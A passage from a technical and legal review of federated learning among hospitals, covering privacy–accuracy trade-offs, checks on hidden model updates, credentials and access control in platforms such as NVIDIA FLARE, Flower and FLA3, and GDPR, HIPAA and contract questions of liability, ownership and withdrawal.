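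Other tasks lose almost no accuracy. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites a federated breast cancer model that reached 96.1% accuracy at an epsilon of about 1.9, compared with 96.0% for a model trained on pooled data without noise. The same review reports losses of 5–10% at similar epsilons when data have many variables or classes of unequal size. In *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a federated model reached 81.7% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 and 85.7% at 16.

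Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on pooled data, so their results do not reflect the extra noise needed when each hospital protects its own updates. Losses should be larger at the same epsilon in a federation without secure aggregation.

### Small sites and rare conditions

Noise does more damage where there are few patients. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hardly matters to a total of 10,000, but it can change a total of 20 by half. Clipping adds to the problem. Unusual cases often produce large gradients because the model predicts them badly, and clipping shrinks these the most.

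On the smallest chest X-ray dataset, with 12,000 training images, the AUC of the model pretrained on photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at the strictest privacy setting. Across the five datasets, the four pretrained models did worst on patients aged 70 and over. Strict privacy widened the gap between age groups for three of these models and narrowed it slightly for the fourth. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed much of the unequal harm to reusing training settings chosen for models trained without noise. Hospitals should therefore retune these settings after adding noise.

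*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* shows both problems in one federation, where about 2% of admissions ended in death. All five care units used the same noise settings, but epsilon ranged from 1.19 in the emergency department to 9.12 in labour and delivery. A record in a small unit enters training batches more often, so the same noise protects it less. The smaller units would need much more noise to match the emergency department's epsilon.

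The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.896, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a condition is rare, fell from 0.255 to 0.215. At the chosen alarm threshold, the share of correct alarms fell from 22% to 14%, but the share of deaths the model caught rose from 44% to 67%. Training took 4.1 times as long because the software had to calculate a separate gradient for every record. These figures come from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

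The stated epsilons also overstate the protection for patients who died. To balance the classes, four of the units first created artificial death records by blending real ones. In the emergency department, the figures imply about 40 artificial records for every real one. The privacy calculation counts each row separately, but one real patient influenced many rows.

### Checking updates that nobody can see

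Hiding individual updates from the server also hides any errors in them. Suppose the hospital with 6,000 patients wants the shared value of a weight to be 0.9 instead of 0.44, which requires a total of 9,000. The other two hospitals contribute 200 and 1,200, so it reports 7,600, as though its own value were 1.27. The server sees only the total and cannot tell which hospital caused the change. A hospital could do similar damage by accident if it recorded a laboratory value in the wrong units.

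An aggregator that reads the individual updates could take their median, which would be 0.4 here whether the third hospital reported 0.5 or 1.27. It could also discard outliers. Kerkouche and colleagues note that most such defences need the individual updates, so they do not work with secure aggregation. They mention two that are compatible with it, but these reduce each number in an update to its sign, which slows training.

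Outlier checks can also reject honest hospitals, such as a children's hospital whose updates are unusual because its patients are. In the five-unit study, one method averaged only the largest group of similar updates. It ranked patients less well than three of the other four methods, and the study suggests that it sometimes discarded updates from a unit that had useful information about deaths.

The federation can instead limit the size of each update. In the example, if no hospital may report a value above 1, the third hospital can raise the average to 0.74 but not to 0.9. A dishonest hospital could ignore the limit, so the server needs proof that the hidden update obeys it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a number lies within a range without revealing the number. ACORN, the extension of secure aggregation mentioned earlier, checks limits on hidden updates. *Private Retrieval, Computing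 and Learning* (2021) describes BREA as the first single-server secure aggregation protocol that also withstands participants who send arbitrary values.

An update can pass a range proof and still be harmful, because the proof cannot show that a hospital labelled its scans correctly or trained on real patient data. Small harmful changes can add up over many rounds. If ten hospitals of equal size may each change a weight by at most 1 per round, one of them can move the average by 0.1 per round, or by 5 over 50 rounds if the others do not offset the change. A tighter limit reduces this risk but restricts honest hospitals with unusual patients.

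Hospitals can also test each new shared model on their own patients' data. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend validating locally, returning to an earlier model if performance falls, and pausing sites that repeatedly fail validation or send abnormal updates. With secure aggregation, a coordinator may notice that the shared model has become worse but not know which site to pause.

Repeating a round without each hospital in turn can show how each one affects the model, but it can also expose their updates. If the other hospitals send the same updates again, subtracting the new total from the old one gives the missing hospital's exact update. Kerkouche and colleagues show that comparing sums over many rounds can also identify sites that deliberately damage the model. This method relies on the same leakage that allows membership inference, so a federation that prevents the leakage also loses this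 way of finding attackers.

Contracts can require data checks and make hospitals liable for harmful updates, but the partners must first establish which hospital sent them. Each hospital could keep a signed copy of its updates for an independent auditor. The auditor could then read the individual updates that secure aggregation had hidden, so the hospitals would have to trust the auditor instead.

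## Trust boundaries between hospital systems

Masks, encryption and noise protect what a hospital sends out. But the hospital must also accept instructions from a server it may not control, and run a training program, often written elsewhere, on a computer that can read patient records.

An administrative domain is the set of systems, accounts and rules under one institution's control. A trust boundary is a line at which one domain must decide whether to accept another's identities, code or messages. A hospital has to decide:

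- whose identity to accept
- whose code to run beside patient data
- which network connections to allow, and who may start them
- what to log, and who may read the log

A hospital deciding who should have access has better information about its own staff than about staff at other hospitals. When one of its employees leaves, the personnel department knows, and IT can close the account that day. In a federation of ten, each hospital depends on the other nine to close their former employees' accounts promptly.

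### Authentication, authorisation and accounting

Authentication establishes which person or computer is making a request. Authorisation determines whether the request is allowed. Accounting keeps a record that someone can check afterwards.

Suppose a researcher at hospital 1 asks to train a heart failure model on hospital 3's records. Authentication confirms that the request comes from her account. Authorisation checks that hospital 3 has joined the heart failure study, that its approval is still current and that she may start training runs. Accounting logs her name, the study, the time and the decision.

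A system can do one of these well and still fail at the others. With authentication alone, a genuine partner could train on hospital 3's records for a study that hospital 3 never joined. Without accounting, nobody could later tell which models had used those records.

In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) report that 87 of 89 healthcare studies of federated learning did not authenticate the computers taking part. The figure comes from their own earlier review, *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (2024). They also cite an estimate that only about 5% of healthcare studies involve a real deployment, and a simulation on one computer has no outside machines to authenticate. The figure therefore mainly shows how little of the research deals with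 the problems of running a federation, not how many hospital networks were open to strangers.

### What a certificate proves

A digital certificate is a file that links a name to a public key. A certificate authority, which everyone in the federation has agreed to trust, signs the file. When a hospital's computer connects to the server, it signs a fresh message with the matching private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. In mutual TLS, a common form of encrypted connection, the server proves its identity to the hospital the same way.

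A successful certificate check shows that the computer at the other end has the private key for, say, "hospital-a", and that the authority approved that name. It does not show who is using the computer. Someone may have copied the key, or the researcher who requested it may have changed jobs. A certificate stays the same after the authority issues it, even when people's jobs and approvals change.

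In NVIDIA FLARE, open-source software for federated learning, a site's certificate is valid for 1,095 days (three years) by default, according to NVIDIA's *Cert Command*. If the hospital's ethics approval covers one year, the certificate stays valid for two years after the approval expires.

It helps to have researchers log in through their own institutions, which can close their accounts when they leave. APPFLx handles these logins through Globus, an identity service for researchers. However, someone who still works at a hospital may not be approved for a particular study.

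### Outside code beside patient data

A training program has to read patient records, so a malicious one could copy them into something that looks like a model update or send them out separately. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, since the program could send the records without masking them.

NVIDIA's *Identity Security* raises the concern that a hospital may trust FLARE itself but not the code that a partner's researchers bring to a study. Each hospital can therefore set its own policy on who may run jobs on its machines and what those jobs may do.

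FLARE 2.8 added a list of approved software components. By default, a job fails if it tries to load any other component. But NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* explains that the software skips this check for jobs that include their own code, which are the jobs hospitals have most reason to worry about. A hospital that accepts such jobs has to review the code, isolate it, or both.

One way to isolate a job is to run it in a container, a restricted environment with access only to the files and settings the job needs. Without one, FLARE starts each job as an ordinary process that inherits all the main program's settings. If those include the password for a heart disease database, a job for a lung cancer study can read it. NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support* warns that running jobs this way does not isolate studies and recommends a suitably configured container for jobs that need isolation.

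A container limits which records a program can reach, but the program can still misuse the ones it needs. The hospital can also control what leaves its network. For example, FLARE lets a site add differential privacy noise to every outgoing update, whatever the job's own settings are. Since version 2.8, FLARE can also send a job's log to the server while the job is running, so if a forgotten debugging command prints a patient's record, the server could receive it. Each site can change how its logs are streamed.

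### Connections that only the hospital can start

A firewall controls which connections may cross the edge of a network. Hospital firewalls commonly allow computers on the hospital network to connect to approved outside addresses but block connections that start outside. This prevents both attackers on the internet and the server that runs a federation from connecting directly to a hospital computer.

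The hospital starts every exchange. Its computer contacts the server at regular intervals to check for work, and the server sends the current model in its reply. After training, the hospital's computer opens another connection and uploads its update. The server cannot open a connection to a computer that has stopped checking in, so a computer switched off for maintenance looks the same as one that has failed.

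Outbound-only connections reduce the ways into a hospital's network, but they do not make the replies safe. A reply can contain a malicious training program even when the hospital opened the connection.

The server also has to accept incoming connections, which is a problem if one of the hospitals hosts it. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, describe a federation between Utrecht and Heidelberg that had this problem. The two centres trained a model to outline the organs that radiotherapy should avoid in CT scans of children with abdominal tumours. They had 310 scans from 272 patients. The server was on the network of University Medical Center Utrecht, and firewalls prevented Heidelberg from reaching it.

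The researchers sent the weights through SURFdrive, a cloud storage service. In each round:

1. Heidelberg uploaded its weights to SURFdrive.
2. A stand-in for Heidelberg, running on a computer inside the Utrecht network, downloaded the weights and passed them to the server.
3. The server averaged them with Utrecht's weights and gave the new model to the stand-in.
4. The stand-in put the new model on SURFdrive, and Heidelberg downloaded it.

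The detour added very little time. In each round, training took about 14 minutes at Heidelberg, the slower site, while all uploads and downloads together took about 20 seconds. Ding and colleagues report that transfers took less than 3% of training time.

The researchers chose this route to avoid involving the hospitals' IT departments, because they expected that asking for a firewall change would lengthen the set-up and might raise security concerns. They also cite an earlier pathology project that could not open ports in hospital firewalls. The difficulty was getting permission, since opening a port is technically simple.

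The workaround extended the trust boundary to an outside storage service, where anyone with access to the shared folder could read Heidelberg's weights unless the researchers had encrypted the files separately. The server authenticated a computer in Utrecht as "Heidelberg", so whether the weights came from Heidelberg depended on who could write to the folder. Ding and colleagues did not add homomorphic encryption because the two institutions already had a collaboration agreement. A larger federation, with partners who know each other less well, would have more reason to encrypt and sign the files.

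### How FLA3 enforces an approval

Zhang and colleagues built FLA3 to check approvals while training is running. The name stands for federated learning with authentication, authorisation and accounting. The platform extends Flower, and two members of the team work for Flower Labs, the company behind that framework. They compared data-protection law and research rules in several countries and derived five requirements:

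| Requirement | What it means for a hospital |
|---|---|
| Authenticated institutional participation | The platform can identify the hospital and link it to its ethics approval and data-sharing agreement |
| Study-scoped authorisation | Approval for one study does not cover another |
| Role-based, least-privilege access | A participant may train the model, while an observer may only evaluate it |
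| Temporal validity | Permission ends automatically when an approval, study or agreement ends |
| Accounting and auditability | The platform logs every action that affects security |

Each hospital runs a gateway program that contacts the central server. For each study, the gateway starts a separate, short-lived program to train or evaluate the model. Before the server lets a hospital act, it queries a policy engine, a program that checks whether the access rules permit the action. The rules are written in XACML, an established standard.

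A request has four parts: the hospital $n$, the action $a$, the study $\sigma$ and the current time $\tau$. The engine permits it only if three conditions, or predicates, are all true. The study must not have expired:

$$V_\sigma:\quad \tau < \text{exp}(\sigma)$$

The hospital must belong to the study, and its own membership must not have expired:

$$V_m:\quad n \in \text{members}(\sigma)\ \text{ and }\ \tau < \text{expiry}(n, \sigma)$$

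The hospital's role must allow the action:

$$V_r:\quad \begin{cases} \text{role}(n) = \text{participant} & \text{if } a = \text{train} \\ \text{role}(n) \in \{\text{participant}, \text{observer}\} & \text{if } a = \text{evaluate} \end{cases}$$

This formula assigns each hospital one role, but Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere that a hospital can be a participant in one study and an observer in another. To allow this, the role would have to depend on both the hospital and the study.

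The server checks these conditions when a hospital's gateway registers, when the hospital joins a study, and in every round before it combines the updates. If information is missing or the engine fails, the server refuses the request, which security engineers call failing closed. For example, if nobody has entered an expiry date for hospital 3's membership, the server cannot confirm that the membership is current, so it excludes the hospital. A system that failed open might treat the missing date as permission without a time limit. However, failing closed also means that a typing error can remove an approved hospital in the middle of training.

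The engine logs every decision, along with the information it used. If the operator has set up a signing key, the engine also signs each record, so anyone with the public key can detect a later change. These signatures do not show whether someone has deleted a whole record, but hospitals could guard against this by numbering the records or keeping their own copies.

### An approval that lapses between two rounds

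In this example, the three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and their values for one model weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Each hospital sends the same value in rounds 40 and 41. The study runs until December, but hospital 3's ethics approval ends at midnight on 31 March, and the coordinator has entered that time as the end of its membership. The server checks round 40 ten minutes before midnight and round 41 half an hour after it.

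| | Round 40, 31 March, 23:50 | Round 41, 1 April, 00:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Study still valid | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital 3's membership still valid | Yes | No |
| Hospital 3's role allows training | Yes | Yes |
| Decision for hospital 3 | Permit | Deny |
| New shared value | 0.44 | 0.35 |

If the server checked credentials only at set-up, round 41 would look exactly like round 40. Hospital 3's certificate would still be valid, its update would arrive as usual, and the shared value would be 0.44. Nobody would see an error, even though 60% of the patients in the round came from a hospital without a current approval. Zhang and colleagues warn that a lapse like this could invalidate the entire study's results.

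The check in round 41 keeps hospital 3's update out of the model but may come too late to prevent the processing itself. Hospital 3 could have started training at 23:55 and continued past midnight. Zhang and colleagues count any computation after an approval expires as unauthorised, even if the records never leave the hospital. To prevent such computation, the hospital's own computer would also need to check the deadline and stop training when it passes.

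The rules also depend on someone entering the right dates. If the ethics committee suspended the study on 10 March, the server would keep allowing training until someone updated the record.

Excluding a hospital between rounds affects secure aggregation as any dropout does. The other hospitals may have to help remove its masks, and the server can compare the totals from before and after the exclusion. Zhang and colleagues designed FLA3 to work with secure aggregation and differential privacy but have not yet tested the combination.

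### What the FLA3 deployment and tests established

The team installed FLA3 at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. All five belong to BloodCounts!, a consortium that studies routine blood tests. Some institutions allowed only outbound connections or restricted which software staff could install. The deployment showed that FLA3 could run under these restrictions.

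The five institutions have not yet trained a model together because they are waiting for some approvals. The accuracy results in the paper come from a simulated federation of English blood donation centres.

Zhang and colleagues tested the access rules with 47 artificial requests, and the engine returned the expected decision for all of them. Twenty-eight requests covered ordinary cases, such as an expired study or an observer trying to train. The other 19 were attempts to get around the rules, including six that left out required information and three that supplied the same attribute twice, as a computer might if it identified itself as both an observer and a participant.

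The results show that the engine applies the rules as written, but they do not show that the rules are right, because the team wrote them by hand from its reading of the regulations and also chose the expected answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could contain mistakes and propose formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to find them.

The tests also did not cover a compromised computer. The policy engine runs only on the central server. Someone who took control of that server could skip the check, change an expiry date or use the signing key to create false log entries. An intruder who took over an approved hospital's computer would have a valid key and a current approval, so the server would permit its requests. FLA3 also does not inspect the updates, so an approved hospital could send harmful ones.

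NVIDIA FLARE gives hospitals more control. NVIDIA states that each site defines its own authorisation policy and that the central server cannot override it. A hospital can therefore refuse a job that a compromised server has approved, as long as its own computer is secure. But each hospital then has to maintain its own policy, and a change to a study's approval has to reach every hospital.

### Issuing and revoking credentials in NVIDIA FLARE and Flower

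NVIDIA FLARE has two ways to issue credentials. In the older one, a project-wide administrator creates a package for each site, called a startup kit, that includes the site's private key. The administrator's computer therefore holds every hospital's key at some point, and anyone who copied a key could pose as the hospital it belongs to.

Version 2.8 added a method that keeps the private key at the hospital, which NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes:

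1. The hospital generates a private key and a certificate request on its own computer.
2. It sends only the request to the project administrator.
3. The administrator signs the certificate and returns it with the server's address.
4. The administrator also sends a fingerprint of the authority's own certificate by a separate route, such as a telephone call. The hospital compares it with the file it received.

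Without the fingerprint check, someone who intercepted the reply could replace it with one that pointed to a different authority and server. The software lets hospitals skip this check, so the coordinator may want to require it.

The newer method does not directly support homomorphic encryption, because every site needs matching settings and nobody distributes them centrally. NVIDIA tells federations that want this encryption to use the older method, which lets sites hide their updates from the server but requires them to trust the project administrator with their private keys.

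Flower identifies sites by public keys. The server checks a signed timestamp with each request, which stops one site from impersonating another, but by default any site may connect. A federation that keeps this default could therefore receive encrypted, signed messages from sites that nobody has approved. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains that to admit only known hospitals, the operator has to switch on a separate setting and register each hospital's public key.

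| | NVIDIA FLARE | Flower |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect by default | Sites with a certificate from the project's authority | Any site |
| How long a site's credential lasts | 1,095 days, unless the administrator chooses another period | No expiry date described for a registered key |
| How to exclude a site | Disable it on the server | Unregister its key |
| Whether the site can return | Yes, with the same certificate, once an administrator enables it | Only with a new key |

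Disabling a site in FLARE blocks it even after the server restarts, because the server keeps a list of disabled sites. NVIDIA's *System Command* notes that disabling a site does not revoke its certificate. FLARE's certificate commands can initialise an authority, request a certificate and approve one, but none revokes one. In Flower, unregistering a key bars the site from current and future training runs.

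FLARE now also lets administrators assign sites and researchers to particular studies, a feature that Zhang and colleagues said it lacked. Administrators can change these assignments while the server is running, but the commands NVIDIA lists have no option for an end date. In the example, someone would have to remember to remove hospital 3 on 31 March.

Removing a researcher from a study may not end her access. A FLARE certificate can list the studies its holder may enter. If hers lists the heart failure study, she can keep logging in to it until the certificate expires, even after an administrator removes her from the study's list. If she has administrative rights, she can also add other people, who keep their access after her certificate expires. Certificates that last days or weeks would reduce this risk, and each hospital can still block her from running jobs on its own machines.

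In August, Flower (2026) announced version 1.35, its newest release, which has a safer default for the interface that training programs use to communicate with the main software. The interface used to accept connections from other computers, but it now accepts them only from the same machine unless the operator changes the setting.

Hospitals can test whether certificate revocation works before they connect any patient data. The *Appendices* to the federated learning guide from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, recommend trying to connect with a revoked certificate and confirming that the server refuses it. The guide suggests checking authentication automatically every five minutes and treats accepting an unauthorised participant as seriously as a confirmed data leak. When a new site joins, the coordinator should record when the site's certificate expires and who is responsible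 for revoking it.

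## Laws, contracts and the trusted coordinator

Hospitals have to settle three questions through law and contracts, usually before the first training round: whether each hospital has permission to train on its patients' records, who is liable for a breach and who owns the finished model. Masks can hide a hospital's update, but they do not resolve these questions. Similarly, a policy engine can exclude a hospital whose ethics approval has expired, but a committee has to grant the approval first.

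### Permission to train and liability for a breach

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller, and it needs a legal basis for doing so. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Training on identifiable records counts as processing even if nothing leaves the hospital, so each hospital needs permission for the training itself, whatever the legal status of the update it sends. Zhang and colleagues note that ethics boards and data access committees attach binding conditions to this permission, such as limits on who may take part and for what purpose.

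Hospitals that jointly decide the purpose and method of training may be joint controllers, who must agree how to divide their duties. A company that only runs the server for them would normally be a processor. If several of these organisations share responsibility for harm to a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares. Suppose an intruder copies hospital 1's updates from a server at hospital 3. A patient harmed by this could claim the full amount from hospital 1 if it was partly at fault, for example because it sent its updates without checking how hospital 3 protected them.

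In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally requires a patient's written authorisation for research on identifiable records, or a waiver from a review board. A hospital may also release a limited data set, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can include dates and ZIP codes. The recipient must first sign a data use agreement that lists the permitted uses and who may receive the data. The agreement also forbids the recipient to re-identify or contact patients and requires it to report any misuse it discovers. If model updates count as identifiable patient information, a hospital needs the same kind of permission to send them as to send records.

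The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, adds another authority, the national health data access body, which will issue permits for research. Researchers will work inside secure processing environments and may download only non-personal data from them. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. If a researcher's model updates count as personal data, the researcher could not simply download them and send them to an outside aggregator.

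### Whether a model update is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it does not include a name. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time required.

The argument that an update is not personal data starts with its contents, a long list of numbers that mixes the records of hundreds or thousands of patients. Usually no single number belongs to any one patient. Reconstruction attacks on standard image classifiers have often failed, and a successful one may produce a chest X-ray with no name attached. A company that runs the server and has no medical records of its own may have no realistic way to identify a patient.

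The opposing argument relies on the words "anyone else". Another hospital that treated the same patient may have the original scans. Such scans made the membership attack on the brain-scan federation possible. The Swedish regulator also based its conclusion about the readmission project on what a deliberate attacker could do.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) jointly published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* in June 2025. In it, they warn against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous, and call for a technical and legal analysis of each case.

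Much of the disagreement is about whose knowledge determines whether data are personal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in September 2025, in a case between the EDPS and the EU's Single Resolution Board. It held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data for the sender, who has the key to the codes, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

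On this reasoning, secure aggregation has legal as well as technical value. The operator of a server that receives only masked updates can plausibly argue that a single upload is not personal data in its hands. The argument is much weaker for an unmasked update from a centre with 14 patients.

HIPAA instead lets a hospital treat information as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the remainder could identify anyone, or if a qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. A gradient contains no name or record number, but it may still fail the first test. The 18 kinds include biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying characteristic, and researchers have recovered retinal blood vessels from gradients clearly enough to tell patients apart. A hospital that knows about such attacks would be safer with an expert's assessment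 of its own model and data.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took the central view in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The quotation is taken from *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

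Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that a model is anonymous if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the model itself, and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, are both insignificant. Regulators should assess each claim of anonymity individually. The Opinion excludes special category data, which under the GDPR include health data, so hospitals can borrow its reasoning but cannot treat it as a ruling on medical models.

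Secure aggregation does not help with this test, because it leaves the finished model practically unchanged. Differential privacy can help, but the GDPR does not specify an epsilon at which a model becomes anonymous, so a regulator would have to decide which values make the likelihood of extraction insignificant.

Whether the model is anonymous affects what happens if it was trained unlawfully. Suppose hospital 3 continued training after its approval had expired, and hospitals 1 and 2 now use the finished model. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use if the model is shown to be anonymous and the later use involves no personal data. Otherwise, hospitals 1 and 2 may also be using the model unlawfully. Regulators can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing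 or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data.

### The EU's proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person it relates to. Member states disputed one passage in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March. Under that passage, if an organisation passed information to someone able to identify the person, the information would become personal data only for that recipient.

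For federations, this could have meant that a cloud company with no medical records had no GDPR duties when it held hospital 1's unmasked updates. If the company then sent an update to a partner hospital that had scans of a patient whose data was used to compute it, the update would have been personal data for the partner but not for the company.

The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February to reject the change. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. In governments' March comments, Austria welcomed a compromise that kept the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing an updated one.

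The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier Council working paper proposed asking the EDPB to specify when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The member states also want to allow sensitive data to be used in AI training under new safeguards, a change that could affect hospitals more directly than the definition does. The existing definition remains in force, and when White wrote, negotiations between the institutions could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position.

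### What 21 practitioners reported

While the law remains unsettled, existing federations rely mainly on contracts. Kuo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University held their 21 interviews about cross-silo projects between May and September 2025, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Ten participants worked for platforms, seven were researchers and four worked for organisations that held data. Nine worked in healthcare, three in finance, and the rest in machine learning research or across several fields. Eleven discussed systems already deployed.

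The study compared the interviews with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers mostly addressed technical problems, such as reducing communication and coping with differences between sites' data. The practitioners talked more about organisational problems, such as potential partners who had never heard of federated learning or legal teams that could not agree. One researcher thought a finance project had failed because the researchers on it wanted the product more than the company did.

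All 21 participants said their projects operated within established relationships governed by contracts, which covered the training protocol, what data each party would provide, who could use the model and the penalties for violations. Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator. One participant from finance said that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and would speak only to the coordinating organisation. In a larger healthcare network, an "inner circle" of experienced members made most of the decisions, and the others were content to follow.

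Some participants described work on homomorphic encryption or differential privacy, while others said their projects did not require such techniques. A participant from a healthcare platform said the platform reassured partners by explaining that no data left their sites and by pointing to its accreditations and governance staff. It used no privacy-enhancing technologies because its collaborations did not require them. The platform was still at the proof-of-concept stage, so its experience does not show that a working federation can safely do without these technologies.

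A few participants said homomorphic encryption requires too much computation even to consider for training. Most published measurements are less discouraging, so the participants may have had larger models or heavier calculations in mind.

The study provides limited evidence about hospitals because only two of the 21 participants worked for healthcare organisations with their own data, both in the United States. Almost half the participants came from platforms, which have a commercial interest in the idea that federations need a central organiser. Everyone interviewed had chosen to work on federated learning, so the sample would not have included a hospital that refused to join because a contract did not reassure it.

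Some of this evidence comes from finance, including the remark about partners who would not talk to each other and a prediction that federations would eventually stop relying on one trusted party. Banks compete for customers more directly than many hospitals compete for patients, so concerns about giving away a business advantage may be more typical of finance.

The method may also have exaggerated the contrast between research and practice. For each of six areas, Kuo and colleagues compared the most common problem in the abstracts with the most common one in the interviews, which tends to pick out the largest differences. The interview guide included a direct question about how much participants relied on trust and how much on legal contracts, so it is unsurprising that everyone discussed contracts. The finding that all the participants' projects had a contract is still informative.

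### Whether contracts make secure aggregation unnecessary

The interviews support the view that hospitals can do without secure aggregation. A hospital federation has few members, who know each other's identities. Their contract can forbid the aggregator's staff to copy or analyse individual updates. An established hospital or company that broke the contract would risk lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation, and would probably gain little more than a blurred X-ray of an unknown patient. Secure aggregation also prevents the coordinator from seeing which site sent a faulty update.

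The weakness of this argument is that a contract punishes a breach but does not prevent one, and compensation cannot make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. Kuo and colleagues write that contracts add no defence against attacks, although they give the partners a legal means of retaliation. The hospitals must also discover a breach before they can punish it. An administrator could copy a folder of updates in a few minutes and attack them months later on another computer, without leaving any sign at the hospitals. If the penalty is €1 million but the hospitals would discover only one such breach in 50, the expected penalty is €20,000. The contract also does not bind an intruder who breaks into the server.

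Masking works even if nobody discovers an attempted breach, but hospitals still need a contract to forbid partners from helping the server remove masks and to restrict the use of the finished model, which every site receives unmasked.

Relying on a contract alone is easiest to justify when an independent organisation with no medical records runs the aggregator and every site has many patients. If a partner hospital runs it, the arrangement is hardest to justify, because the hospital's staff may have records of the same people. In the deployments that Kuo and colleagues heard about, a member of the consortium usually ran the aggregator. Masking adds little traffic in a small federation, so the main reason to hesitate over using it is that it prevents inspection of individual updates.

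### Unequal contributions

Suppose the hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients would reach AUCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.86 by training alone, and the shared model reaches 0.87 at all three. The smallest hospital gains 0.09 and the largest gains 0.01, although the largest supplied 60% of the patients. Kuo and colleagues found that when their participants talked about differences between sites, they were often thinking about the amount of data and whether smaller partners would benefit unfairly.

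Existing federations mostly avoid the problem by admitting organisations of similar size, requiring roughly equal contributions and giving every member the final model. These terms are easy to write into a contract, but they can exclude small hospitals, which may need the shared model most.

A federation could instead measure each site's contribution and pay or charge the site accordingly. Researchers have developed many methods for this, but Kuo and colleagues heard of only one real project that had used any of them. In that project, academic researchers made the estimates in a system separate from the federation's own. Secure aggregation makes such measurements harder because it hides each site's update. One participant from a healthcare platform preferred to ask first how all the members would benefit, then whether they needed a finer calculation.

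Participants also suggested settings where members' interests might conflict less. Two small competitors could cooperate against a larger one, or organisations could combine different kinds of data and use the result for different purposes. One participant expected fewer conflicts in projects with a social purpose than in those meant to make money.

### Ownership of the model

Ownership of a model's weights is unclear. Copyright protects human creative work, but a training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. Trade secret law protects information only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, yet every site in a federation receives a complete copy of the model in every round, so one careless site could make the model public.

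The contract therefore has to specify what the law leaves open: who may use the final model, who may sell or license it, and whether a hospital may train it further on its own patients' data. It should also cover the intermediate versions, which may be nearly as good as the final one. Zhang and colleagues note that a platform running several studies must keep them strictly apart, so that participants in one cannot obtain a company's model or findings from another.

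Kuo and colleagues found that most federations had tried nothing more flexible than sharing the model equally. Several participants were interested in other forms of ownership, but for other kinds of collaboration, such as secure inference, in which a hospital can get predictions from a model without receiving the model itself.

### When a hospital withdraws

A hospital can stop sending updates at any time, but its earlier updates have already shaped the model. After a single round, the coordinator could remove them by subtraction. In the example with three hospitals, the shared value is 0.44 and hospital 3's value is 0.5, so the value without hospital 3 is

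$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.44 - 6{,}000 \times 0.5}{4{,}000} = 0.35$$

This no longer works after a second round. Hospitals 1 and 2 began that round from 0.44. Without hospital 3, they would have begun from 0.35 and returned different weights. After 50 rounds, hospital 3 has influenced every update the others sent after the first round, and subtracting its own updates does not remove that influence.

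The coordinator can restore a version of the model saved before the hospital joined, but this discards the training the other hospitals have done since. If the hospital was a founding member, training has to start again. Three of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed wanted guarantees that a member could leave without such losses, and the paper suggests merging the models only once. Each hospital would train its model to completion, and the coordinator would average the results. The coordinator could later subtract a departing hospital's share, as in the first round above. To do so, it would need that hospital's individual weights, which secure aggregation conceals, so the hospital would have to keep a copy and hand it over. A single merge may also produce a less accurate model than many rounds.

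When a patient withdraws consent, the law does not always require the partners to remove the influence of that patient's data from a trained model. Under the GDPR, processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful. HIPAA similarly lets a hospital rely on a patient's authorisation for actions it took before the patient revoked it. But if the model contains personal data, the patient may be able to demand erasure, subject to exceptions for research. The partners should agree in advance whether they may keep using a model after a member leaves, and who would pay for retraining.

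### A risk matrix for academic medical centres

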